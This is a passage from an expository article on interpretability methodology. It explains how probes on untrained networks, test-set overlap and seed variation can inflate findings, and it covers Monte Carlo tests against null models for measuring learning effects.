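n ≥ ln(N/η)/p, with p = (1/(8(d − 1))) × (δ²/(8R²))^d

where N is the number of points and η the accepted probability of failure. For the eight corners of a cube with sides of length 1 and η = 0.01, this gives about 23,000 units. For the 1,024 combinations of ten bits, it gives more than 8 quadrillion. A second bound avoids the exponential dependence on d, but in both cases the guaranteed margin between the classes shrinks exponentially with the number of points, so a probe with limited data may never find the boundary. The theorem also holds for any labels, including meaningless ones. A random layer does nothing special for phonemes or grammar.

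### Recurrence adds context

In speech and text, neighbouring inputs are informative. The word before "run", for example, helps to show whether "run" is a noun or a verb. A recurrent layer picks up such context even with random weights. With a single unit and no nonlinearity, the update is

h_t = w h_{t−1} + x_t = x_t + w x_{t−1} + w² x_{t−2} + …

If w is 0.5, the input from ten steps ago has a weight of 0.001. If w is 0.99, its weight is 0.90.

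Engineers have used this effect since the early 2000s under the name reservoir computing. *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* (2025) gives the basic equations:

r_t = tanh(r_{t−1} W_res + x_t W_in)

y_t = r_t W_out

W_res and W_in are random and fixed, and only the readout, W_out, is trained. This is the same set-up as a linear probe on an untrained recurrent network. Engineers want it to score well, but analysts treat a high score as a warning.

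Reservoirs can do surprisingly well. In *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale*, Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) trained readouts for fixed random networks on about 100 million words. They set the spectral radius of the recurrent weights, which plays the role of w in a large network, to 0.99, because a reservoir forgets too quickly if the value is low and becomes chaotic if it is too high. The largest reservoir, with 65,536 units, preferred the grammatical sentence in 60.5% of test pairs, where chance is 50%. A GPT-2 transformer trained on the same words scored 58.7%, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, scored 67.8%. The reservoir's small lead over the transformer is weak evidence that it is better, because every network saw the text only once. The readout also had 59 million trainable parameters, far more than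 a normal probe.

An untrained transformer gains less from context. In the 2020 speech study, Chrupała and colleagues explained that its phoneme curve is flat because each activation in the first layer already combines all time steps, so depth adds no local context. Work on initialisation helps explain why the curve does not fall either. In *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) showed that attention is nearly uniform when the initial weights used to compute it are small. In a recording with 400 time steps, each step then contributes about 1/400 of the mix, and every position receives almost the same average. That average can't help a probe tell one frame from the next, but the residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, preserves each frame's own information.

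In language models such as GPT-2, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and this restriction alone creates information about position. If the token vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long, and attention is uniform, the averages at positions k and m have a cosine similarity of √(k/m) for k < m. This is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, but 0.71 for positions 10 and 20. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, measured how often the nearer of two positions had the more similar vector. In untrained networks on a string-reversal task, the share rose from 49% in the embeddings to 97% after one layer. A researcher who found word order in a model with this restriction could easily mistake it for something learned.

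### Probes memorise

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares training tasks for LSTMs, then the standard language networks. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs on language modelling, translation, predicting the next sentence and reproducing the input, using 1 to 63 million sentences from the same source. They also included LSTMs with random weights.

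Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and about 50,000 labelled sentences. One task was to predict a word's part of speech from 45 tags. The other used 1,327 supertags, which specify how a word can combine with its neighbours and largely determine the grammatical structure of the sentence. Zhang and Bowman repeated both tasks with 10% and 1% of the labelled sentences. Their baseline gave each word the tag it had most often in the probe's training data. The table gives accuracy for the best recurrent layer:

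| Task and share of probe data | Most frequent tag | Untrained LSTM | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.1% |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 83.9% |

With all the probe's training data, the untrained LSTM came within about 3 points of the best language model on parts of speech and about 8 on supertags. With 1% of that data, it trailed by more than 20 points on both tasks and fell below the baseline.

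Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were recovering the neighbouring words from the random activations and memorising which tags went with which combinations. To test this, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of steps away, from a set of about 1,000 moderately common words. Probes on the untrained LSTMs were more accurate than probes on any trained one. The trained networks did better on grammar even though they held less information about nearby words, which is good evidence that training had given them something beyond word identity.

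"Memorise" is slightly too strong for the untrained LSTM. Its probe beat the most-frequent-tag baseline on new sentences, so the probe had learned some patterns that generalise. The term fits the embedding layer better. Random word vectors contain no grammar, but probes on them scored 90.2% on parts of speech, about the same as the baseline, by memorising a tag for each word.

### Test sets repeat the training data

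A memorised dictionary helps a probe only if the test set contains the same words. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which the probe sees only the representation of a word or phrase, or of a pair of them, and predicts a grammatical or semantic label. They counted the test items that a probe could answer from memory, removed them, and compared trained BERT with a copy that had random weights. Selected results for probes with one hidden layer follow. The scores on the full test sets are calculated from the percentage drops reported in the paper.

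| Task | Items answerable from memory | Trained BERT, full → filtered | Random BERT, full → filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97% | 97% → 84% | 83% → 49% |
| Named entities | 87% | 97% → 87% | 85% → 57% |
| Type of grammatical link | 62% | 93% → 87% | 65% → 44% |
| Whether a link exists | 68% | 90% → 87% | 82% → 80% |
| Relation between two nouns | 3% | 66% → 65% | 26% → 26% |

Accuracy fell more for the random networks in 11 of the 17 datasets. The noun-relation task also supports this explanation, because it has almost no overlap and the gap between trained and random networks was large without any filtering. But overlap doesn't explain everything. After filtering, random BERT still had 80% accuracy at detecting whether two words were grammatically linked.

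Removing the items that can be labelled correctly from memory is bound to lower the score of a probe that relies on memory, so trained BERT's score on the remaining items is more informative than the size of the fall. The 97% figure is also puzzling. Ray Choudhury and Kalra describe the 97% as items that occur in the training data with only one label. A most-frequent-tag rule would get all of them right, but Zhang and Bowman's rule scored 89.9% on the same collection of newspaper text. Their limited vocabulary may account for some of the difference. If the filter also removed words that had occurred with several labels, including the correct one, the remaining items would be those for which the memorised labels are wrong.

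The same problem occurs in brain research. In *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022) used language models to predict the brain scans of 51 people listening to *The Little Prince*. An untrained LSTM did no better than a fixed random vector for each word, and both did better than untrained transformers. The researchers attribute these scores to the brain responding similarly each time the same word recurs. After training, the transformers did better than the LSTM.

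Overlap can also come from time instead of vocabulary. Brain activity changes slowly, so a random split puts near-copies of the test measurements into the training set. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) showed that a model with no linguistic information, which encoded only the similarity between nearby moments, scored very high under such splits. Keeping neighbouring measurements on the same side of the split nearly reversed the ranking of GPT-2's layers, with correlations between the old and new rankings of −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in another. Speech frames carry the same risk, which researchers can avoid by assigning whole recordings to either training or testing.

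### Tracing a high untrained score to its source

Zhang and Bowman's figures show roughly how much word identity, architecture and training each contribute to a score. On parts of speech, random embeddings gave 90.2%, random recurrent layers raised this to 93.8%, and training raised it to 97.0%. Most of the untrained score therefore came from word identity. On supertags, the corresponding scores were 71.6%, 85.4% and 93.1%, so the recurrent architecture contributed more than training did, which makes sense for labels that depend on neighbouring words.

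The same comparison works for other networks. If a probe on the raw input scores as high as one on the untrained layer, the property was already readable in the input. If the untrained layer scores higher, the architecture has made the property easier for the probe to read. The more the score falls when the probe has fewer labels or the test items are new, the more the dataset was responsible for it. With 1% of the labels, the random recurrent layers scored 5 points lower than the random embeddings on parts of speech, so their earlier advantage had depended on plentiful data.

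A trained and an untrained network can reach almost the same probe score with different information, so a high untrained score does not show that training changed nothing. With all the probe data, a language model that read only from left to right scored 84.9% on supertags, slightly below the untrained LSTM, which read in both directions. With a tenth of the data, the language model scored 82.3% and the untrained LSTM scored 77.0%.

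## Comparing a trained network with untrained ones

To measure how much of a score comes from training, a researcher applies the same method to a network with random weights and subtracts its score from the trained network's. The difference, called the learning effect, depends on how the researcher randomises the network and varies from one random network to another, so the comparison needs a carefully chosen null model and a statistical test.

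### Measuring the learning effect

Let T be the score that a method gives a network, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data. With one trained network and B untrained ones, the learning effect is

LE = T_trained − (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_B) / B

Suppose a probe scores 0.80 on the trained network and 0.70, 0.71, 0.72, 0.73 and 0.74 on five untrained ones. The untrained scores average 0.72, so the learning effect, which is the trained network's score minus this average, is 0.08. The untrained scores have a standard deviation of 0.016, so the trained network is about five standard deviations above their average. Researchers often report this number of standard deviations as Z, which measures how large the learning effect is relative to the random variation among untrained networks.

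The trained and untrained networks should differ only in their weights. Both need the same inputs, labels, data split and probe, and the same procedure for choosing settings, although the chosen settings may differ. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared six networks pretrained on EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp) with randomly initialised copies. When the researchers trained both versions on a task, they gave the random copies a higher learning rate, because a shared rate would have under-trained those copies and exaggerated the benefit of pretraining.

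The same study shows why comparing a trained network with one random copy is not enough. The scores of two random copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average. The largest gap was in detecting Alzheimer's disease, where the two copies scored 0.857 and 0.741 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. In detecting a brain response called the P300, probes on five of the six pretrained networks beat those on the random copies by 0.032 to 0.065. The smallest gain is about as large as the average difference between two random copies.

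Choosing the layer by its test score adds another error, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Across 36 combinations of network, dataset and initialisation, Jeon and colleagues found that this practice raised the reported peak score by 0.034 on average, compared with choosing the layer on separate validation data. In nine of these combinations, an intermediate layer appeared to beat the output layer only because it was chosen using the test data.

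A real peak in probe scores may come from the network's architecture rather than its training. When researchers probed their own network for imagined movements, it scored 0.708 at an early stage and 0.507 at its output. The scores of a copy with random weights followed the same curve, so pretraining had not created the peak.

Averaging over layers can hide where learning occurred. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) looked for traces of memorised text in the language model Pythia-70M. The trained network's score averaged 0.323 across layers, against 0.188 for an untrained copy, which can't have memorised anything. The average learning effect was therefore 0.135, and nearly three fifths of the trained network's average score was present without training. The two networks differed more clearly in which layers scored high, with the trained network peaking at 0.643 in the fourth layer.

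### The dead salmon argument

In 2009 Bennett, Miller and Wolford put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and an analysis that tests each one without correcting for the number of tests will find some responses by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, revised November 2026) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because its methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

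The paper treats an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, which can fail in four ways:

- **Estimation error:** the finding depends on the particular inputs or measurements that the researcher happened to sample.
- **Misspecification:** none of the explanations that the method can produce fits well, as when a researcher fits a linear probe to a property that the network stores nonlinearly.
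- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, so more data of the same kind can't decide between them.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measures one thing and reports another, for instance by presenting probe accuracy as evidence that the network uses a property.

The paper attributes the field's false findings to a common cause, non-identifiability. Comparing a trained network with untrained ones doesn't solve that problem, because when two explanations fit equally well, the comparison can't show which is right. It is most useful against the fourth failure, in which a researcher presents decodability as evidence of learning. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses rather than test them.

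### The Monte Carlo test

The paper's remedy is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the trained network's score comes from the same distribution as the scores of the null models. The researcher draws B null models, runs the whole analysis on each, and calculates

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1)

If the null hypothesis is true, the trained network is one more random draw. It is then equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it has a 1/(B + 1) chance of coming first.

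| Null scores at least as high | p with B = 20 | p with B = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 1/101 = 0.0099 |
| 1 | 2/21 = 0.095 | 2/101 = 0.020 |
| 4 | 5/21 = 0.24 | 5/101 = 0.0495 |
| 5 | 6/21 = 0.29 | 6/101 = 0.059 |

To reach the usual 5% threshold with 20 untrained networks, the trained network has to beat them all. With 100, up to four can match or beat it. The five untrained networks in the earlier example can't give a p-value below 1/6 (about 0.17), even though Z was about 5.

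*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that omitting the added 1s and dividing the plain count by B makes p too small. With B = 20, a trained network that did worse than exactly one null model would get p = 1/20 = 0.05 and pass. A network with no learning effect does at least that well 2 times in 21, so the false-positive rate would be 9.5% instead of 5%.

The error becomes serious with many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of exactly zero, and standard corrections for multiple tests would leave those zeros unchanged. Testing every neuron in a large network this way would cause the same problem.

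Testing each layer separately also calls for a correction for multiple comparisons. For 12 layers, the Bonferroni method divides the 0.05 threshold by 12, which gives 0.0042. A test with 100 null models can't produce a p-value that low, and the researcher would need at least 239. The researcher can use fewer null models by taking the best layer's score from each network, trained and untrained, and comparing these scores in a single test.

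Even when the null models have fully random weights, an untrained network can pass the test at the 5% threshold one time in twenty, and more often if the researcher tests every layer and reports the best result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore goes too far when it states that no dead salmon artefacts can remain with such null models. The test also covers only one trained network, so it can't show that another training run would give the same result.

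### Choosing a null model

The formula works with any null model, but the meaning of a low p-value depends on what the null model lacks. In the table, a block is one of a transformer's repeated layers.

| Null model | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original step-0 weights | the architecture and this run's starting weights | Has the score risen since training began? |
| Weights redrawn with matched statistics | the architecture, and the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Does the score depend on the arrangement of the weights, beyond their size? |
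| Random blocks with trained embeddings | the architecture and the learned token vectors | Do the trained blocks do better than random blocks that receive the same token vectors? |
| One block redrawn | all the trained weights outside that block | Does the score depend on what this block learned? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | the architecture and the training so far | Did later training raise the score? |
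| Shuffled labels | the trained network and its activations | Do the activations carry any information about the labels? |
| Random rotation | all distances and angles between activation vectors | Does the finding depend on individual neurons? |

Each training run has only one set of step-0 weights. Comparing the trained network with that set alone can't give a p-value below 1/2, so a researcher who needs a lower one has to draw more untrained networks from the same initialiser.

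Step-0 weights also differ from trained weights in size. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* therefore includes networks with random weights that match the mean and variance of each trained matrix. On several measures of sparse autoencoders, these matched networks resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 network did. If a trained network scores better than the step-0 network but not the matched ones, the change in weight size may explain the whole gain.

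Whether the untrained network should keep the trained embeddings depends on the claim. A researcher who asks whether the model learned a property should randomise the embeddings too, because they are a product of training. If the claim is that the later layers computed the property, the untrained network should keep the trained embeddings. Otherwise, the researcher will credit the later layers with information the embeddings already contain.

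Randomising the weights of one block works best when the researcher measures that block's output. Later blocks receive inputs unlike those in training, so a lower score there could simply mean that the network no longer works properly. The residual connection also carries earlier information past the random block, which can keep the score high.

Shuffling the labels tests much less than the other comparisons do. Jeon and colleagues applied it to a baseline with no neural network, which predicted emotions from the strength of the EEG signal in five frequency bands. The baseline scored between 0.168 and 0.220, but averaged about 0.12 when the training labels were shuffled. None of 500 shuffles matched the real score, so p was 1/501, or 0.002. This is strong evidence that the frequency bands carry information about emotion, but it can't be evidence of learned representations because the baseline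 has no network. All six pretrained networks scored below this baseline.

Permutation tests assume that observations are independent, but neighbouring speech frames are not, so shuffling frame labels one by one can make a result look more certain than it is. Shuffling labels also differs from using a control task, which gives every occurrence of a word the same random label so that a probe can memorise the label.

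A control with "random" in its name isn't necessarily a chance baseline. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used shuffled labels and also a random projection that reduced each representation to 64 numbers. This second control keeps the real labels and part of the original information, so the paper treats it as a test of how much information survives compression.

### Why rotation leaves a linear probe unchanged

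A rotation turns all activation vectors together, without changing their lengths or the angles between them. The following example has two neurons and rotates their activations by 45 degrees:

| Activations | Has the property | Rotated activations |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | (0, 1.41) |
| (1, −1) | yes | (1.41, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | no | (−1.41, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | no | (0, −1.41) |

Before the rotation, the first neuron alone shows whether the property is present in each of the four cases. Afterwards, a threshold on either neuron gets at most three right. A linear probe still gets all four right by adding the two neurons' activations, because the sum is 1.41 when the property is present and −1.41 when it is absent.

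The same holds for any rotation matrix Q, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. If a probe has weights w on the original activations h, a probe on the rotated activations Qh can use the weights Qw:

(Qw) · (Qh) = wᵀQᵀQh = w · h

The predictions are the same. An L2-regularised probe also pays a penalty for large weights, proportional to the sum of their squares, and that stays the same too:

|Qw|² = wᵀQᵀQw = |w|²

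Every probe on the original activations therefore has a counterpart on the rotated ones with the same error and penalty, so training selects matching probes. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) proves this for logistic regression. A rotation test of such a probe will find no difference, whether or not the network learned anything. Rotation doesn't change cosine similarities either.

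Some common choices break the invariance to rotation. An L1 penalty does so because it sums the absolute values of the weights. In the example, rotation turns the weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which raises the sum from 1 to 1.41. Ng also lists decision trees that split on one feature at a time, and warns that the invariance is lost if each feature is rescaled to the same variance before the data is reduced to its main directions. Many probing studies rescale activations in this way, so a small change after rotation may come from the rescaling.

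Rotating a layer is a useful test when a claim concerns single neurons. If the rotated neurons match concepts as well as the original ones did, the network's own neurons have no special role. *The Signs Were Always There* makes claims about individual dimensions of language models but tests them against models with random weights. None of the 175 features reached the threshold in two of the random models, and 11 did in the third. This comparison, which used one seed, shows that training made the dimensions more readable. Rotating the trained layer would show whether they are also more readable than other directions in it.

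### Three probing experiments

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the Monte Carlo test to three probing tasks. Each task uses 100 null models and tenfold cross-validation, in which the probe trains on nine tenths of the data and predicts the remaining tenth, with a different tenth held out each time.

In the first experiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews and trained a linear probe at every layer to classify the sentences as positive or negative. The probes on the trained network all did far better than random guessing, but none differed significantly from the probes on 100 randomly reinitialised networks. At a 5% threshold, this means that for each layer, at least five of the random networks did as well as the trained one.

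A random network can do well here because an average of random word vectors still reveals which words occurred, and words such as "wonderful" and "boring" indicate the sentiment. Success on this task is therefore not evidence that BERT learned about sentiment, though it may still have done so. Each probe on BERT had 769 parameters and was trained on only 900 examples, so a modest effect of learning could easily have gone undetected. The trained network's advantage also tended to grow in the later layers, which suggests that the effect may be real.

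The second experiment used logistic regression to predict parts of speech from BERT's activations for single tokens in 500 sentences of newspaper text. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only these layers were significantly better than random networks, and the effects were much smaller than in the comparison with a majority-class baseline.

The other layers also contain information about parts of speech. Random layers preserve much of what the token embeddings contain, so training could improve the score only a little. The paper suggests a contrasting task whose answer can't be read linearly from the tokens. Zhang and Bowman's supertags come closer to meeting that condition, since a word's supertag is harder to predict from the word alone than its part of speech is.

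In the third experiment, the researchers used ridge regression, a linear method with an L2 penalty, to predict the latitude and longitude of places around the world from Pythia-160m's activations, averaged over the tokens of each place name. They scored the predictions by R², the share of variance explained. The null models had random blocks but kept the trained embeddings.

The embeddings had an R² of about 0.45, about 100 standard deviations above random guessing. R² fell to about 0.38 after the last random block. The trained network did only slightly better than these null models in the early layers, but about 25 standard deviations better in the final layers. The paper concludes that the model "eventually learns to encode space explicitly" beyond what the embeddings contain.

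That conclusion needs a second comparison. A network whose blocks passed the embeddings on unchanged would score 0.45 at every layer, beating a null model at 0.38 without computing anything about geography. The test therefore shows that the trained blocks preserve or improve the spatial information better than random ones do. Showing that they add to it also requires a score above 0.45. A Z of 25 isn't enough to show this, because even a small difference is many standard deviations when the random networks' scores hardly vary. If those scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, a Z of 25 would be a difference of 0.05.

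Larger models clearly pass the second comparison. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, probed two of them on a similar set of places and chose the layer without using the test data:

| R² for latitude / longitude | Average of the name's input embeddings | Chosen layer |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.52 / 0.60 | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

### Objections to the comparison

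A trained network can contain the information even if its result fails to beat the null. As the part-of-speech experiment shows, a property can be easy to decode from both the trained and untrained networks. The test concerns only the difference between them, and a high p-value may mean that the study was too small to detect it. To claim that training had no important effect, a researcher needs a confidence interval for the learning effect that is narrow enough to exclude any difference that would matter.

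Differences between scores also shrink near the maximum. In Zhang and Bowman's study, training removed just over half of the untrained network's errors on both supertags and parts of speech, but this raised the score by 7.7 points on supertags and only 3.2 on parts of speech. Reporting the share of errors removed makes such results easier to compare, although mislabelled data may put the true maximum below 100%.

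The compression affects the size of the learning effect more than the p-value, because the p-value depends only on how the networks rank, and rescaling all the scores doesn't change the ranks. But if the trained network and the random ones all reach 100%, every random network's score counts as "at least as high" as the trained network's, and p is 1. The researcher then needs a harder task, a simpler probe or fewer labels. Using fewer labels revealed large differences in Zhang and Bowman's study, but it doesn't always help. When Jeon and colleagues cut the training labels to 10%, the advantage of pretraining grew by more than 0.02 in only 5 of 18 cases.

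For place coordinates, beating a random network is also a weak test. Barenholtz obtained an R² of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude from GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors learned from word co-occurrence. Vectors for specific Wikipedia articles, which also involve no processing of context, reached 0.79 on both and matched Pythia-2.8B, though they had the advantage that each one already belonged to the correct place and came from the same source as the dataset. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for such results. In its model of word co-occurrence, a linear probe can easily read coordinates from the learned vectors.

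A high R² also doesn't show that a model has a detailed map. Guessing the average location of each place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, Llama-2-7B's predicted latitudes correlated only 0.35 with the true ones. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, every representation predicted that continent's coordinates worse than a constant guess.

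Stronger claims need harder baselines, but a random network is still useful for testing the claim that training mattered. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tries to detect whether a model has already seen a set of test questions, requires a task with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of items. A random network can also be the stronger baseline. When Jeon and colleagues classified stages of sleep, five of the six pretrained networks beat the frequency-band baseline, but three of those five scored lower than their random copies.

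Probing a random network takes little compute, because the researcher doesn't have to train the network, only run the inputs through it once and fit the probe. Rotations and shuffled labels take even less, because they reuse stored activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the Monte Carlo test is valid for any number of null models, and that 20 are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05.

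However, using only 20 null models makes it easier to miss a real effect. Suppose a random network has a 2% chance of matching or beating the trained one. The trained network then beats all 20 null models with a probability of 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and misses the 5% threshold the rest of the time. With 100 null models, it can meet the threshold even if four match or beat it, and it succeeds about 95% of the time. Twenty are a reasonable start when the learning effect is large, but a study that finds no significant difference with 20 should use more before concluding anything.

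## Variation between training runs and between probes

"Controlling for random initialisation" can mean comparing a trained network with untrained ones, which shows whether training changed the network's score. It can also mean training the same network several times from different seeds and repeating the analysis on each copy, which shows whether another training run would give a similar result. A study that compares one trained network with 100 untrained ones can't show this, because it has only one training run.

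Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, distinguish the artifact, one particular set of trained weights, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, training data and objective. A single network is enough for a claim about the artifact, but in most papers, researchers want to make a claim about the procedure, so they need to know how much its results vary between training runs.

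### Three sources of variation

Probing scores vary with the target model's seed, which sets its initial weights and often the order of its training data. They also vary with the probe's seed and the sample of inputs.

Suppose that models trained from different seeds vary by 2 points (one standard deviation) and that probes on the same model vary by 0.5. With M models and P probes on each, the standard error of the average score is

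SE = √(2²/M + 0.5²/(M × P))

| Trained models | Probes per model | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.06 | none |
| 1 | 10 | 2.01 | none |
| 3 | 1 | 1.19 | ±5.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.92 | ±2.6 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.90 | ±2.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 | ±1.5 |

The standard error is about 2.0 points with ten probes on one model, but about 0.9 with five models and one probe each. Adding more probes to a single model can't bring it below 2. One model also gives no estimate of how much models vary, so the researcher can't calculate an interval. With three models the interval is still wide, because three scores give a poor estimate of that variation.

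Repeated probes of one model can be mistaken for replication. Ten probes whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points give a standard error of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16 points. This standard error is right for a claim about that one model, but about 13 times too small for a claim about the training procedure.

The formula leaves out the error from sampling inputs. On 1,000 independent test items, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points from this source. Researchers usually test every model on the same items, and if the models all fail on the same ones, adding models doesn't reduce this error. With five models and one probe each, the total standard error would then be about 1.6 points instead of 0.9.

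Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap method accounts for variation in both models and test items. It draws a new set of models from the available ones, with replacement, does the same for the test items, and recalculates the average score. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much the average would vary. They used it to compare two ways of reducing gender bias in BERT, which differed by 0.064 on their measure of bias. Resampling only the models gave p = 0.005, and resampling only the 60 occupations in the test gave p = 0.053. Resampling both gave p = 0.132, so the difference that seemed significant when only the models were resampled was compatible with chance.

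### How much the probe's seed matters

Variation between probes often matters very little. *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (2023) tested probes for grammatical structure on sentences filled with randomly sampled words. For each language, it used three probe seeds and five random versions of the sentences, and the largest standard deviation was 0.35 points.

The variation can be much larger. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), which probes language models for syntax, the standard deviation of probe accuracy over three seeds ranged from 0 to 6.4 points across models. For the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, the three scores were 60%, 48% and 63%. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B beat the instruction-tuned version by 10 and 13 points with two seeds and tied with it on the third. Every score in the comparison is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests a test set of only 48 items. At 60% accuracy,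 a set that small would add a sampling error of about 7 points.

Even small variation between probe seeds can reverse the ranking of layers that score almost the same. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports accuracies of 97.48% and 97.31% for two layers with one probe seed, but 97.38% and 97.48% with another. Ranking the layers by description length, the paper's own measure, gave consistent results across probe seeds. This doesn't show that the ranking would hold for a model trained from another seed, which might have a different best layer.

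### Image networks that agree on the answer but not on the similarities

In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies each of two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories, and ten copies of the larger AlexNet on ImageNet photographs. The copies of each network differed only in their initial weights and were trained on the images in the same order.

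They then applied RSA to pairs of copies. For each layer, they recorded the activations for 1,000 test images and calculated the distances between all 499,500 pairs of images. They measured consistency as the squared correlation between the distances in one copy and those in another, averaged over the 45 pairs of copies.

The copies agreed closely in the first layer and less in later ones. Consistency fell to 44% in one of the small networks, 71% in the other and 62% in AlexNet. The 44% corresponds to a correlation of 0.66, even though all ten copies of that network classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of test images correctly. Changing the seed made about as much difference as training on entirely different images of the same categories.

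The copies differed mostly in how they represented images within a category, such as which cats had similar activations. When the researchers averaged the activations for each category and compared only the distances between these averages, such as the distance from cats to trucks, consistency in the final layer of the first network rose from 44% to 88%. The training task does not require any particular arrangement of images within a category. A probe for the category would probably have missed this variation, because the copies all identify categories about equally well.

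Consistency between runs was high after the first pass through the training data and fell as accuracy rose. The size of the differences also depends on how the network is trained. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised consistency from 44% to 65% at the best setting. In an earlier experiment with two seeds, Mehrer, Kriegeskorte and Kietzmann (2018), in *Beware of the beginnings*, found that adding noise to the activations and replacing ReLU with a function with an upper limit sometimes made consistency almost perfect.

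These results mean that when a study uses RSA to compare a single network with a brain, a good or bad match may be partly luck. The 2020 paper recommends treating networks like the participants in an experiment and analysing a group of them.

### Language models trained more than once

Retraining a language model is expensive, so researchers mostly rely on a few public collections. Sellam and colleagues released the MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT that differ in their initial weights and the order of their training data. Each took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips. The Mistral project trained ten GPT-2 models in the same year. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) made the broadest collection, PolyPythias, by adding nine new runs to each of five small models in the Pythia series. They also mention a set of ten Llama 2 models, which its makers did not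 release.

| Collection | Training runs | Parameters per model | Saved checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | one size, BERT-Base | final model, plus 28 earlier ones for five runs |
| Mistral | 10 | 124 or 355 million | 600 per run |
| PolyPythias | 50 | 14 to 410 million | 154 per run |
| Llama 2 reruns | 10 | 7 billion | 21 analysed, none public |

Sellam and colleagues separated the effect of the model's seed from that of the probe's by training small classifiers on the frozen activations of the MultiBERTs, with five classifier seeds per model. The classifiers decided whether a pronoun and a noun refer to the same person. Their accuracy hardly varied between models, at 62.6% ± 1.2. Sellam and colleagues measured gender bias as the correlation between a classifier's preference for male or female pronouns in each occupation and the share of men and women in that occupation.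 This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

The averages of the five classifiers for each model had a standard deviation of 0.11. If the model's seed made no difference, these averages would vary no more than averages of five classifiers drawn at random from the whole pool, which had a standard deviation of 0.05. Most of the variation therefore came from BERT's training. More probes still helped to show which models differed. With 25 classifiers on each of five models, the averages for four of the models moved closer together, and the fifth remained clearly different.

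The original BERT, the basis for thousands of papers, scored below all 25 retrained copies on a question-answering test and above all of them at recognising duplicate questions. Small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this.

PolyPythias is more reassuring about standard probing tasks. Van der Wal and colleagues probed the models for seven properties, including parts of speech, grammatical links, sentiment and topic, and found that scores followed similar paths through training in every run. Scores in models of different sizes also rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.99, and the researchers conclude that small models are a good guide to larger ones. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it pools all seven tasks and all checkpoints. It would be high as long as scores rise during training and some tasks are harder than others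 in every model.

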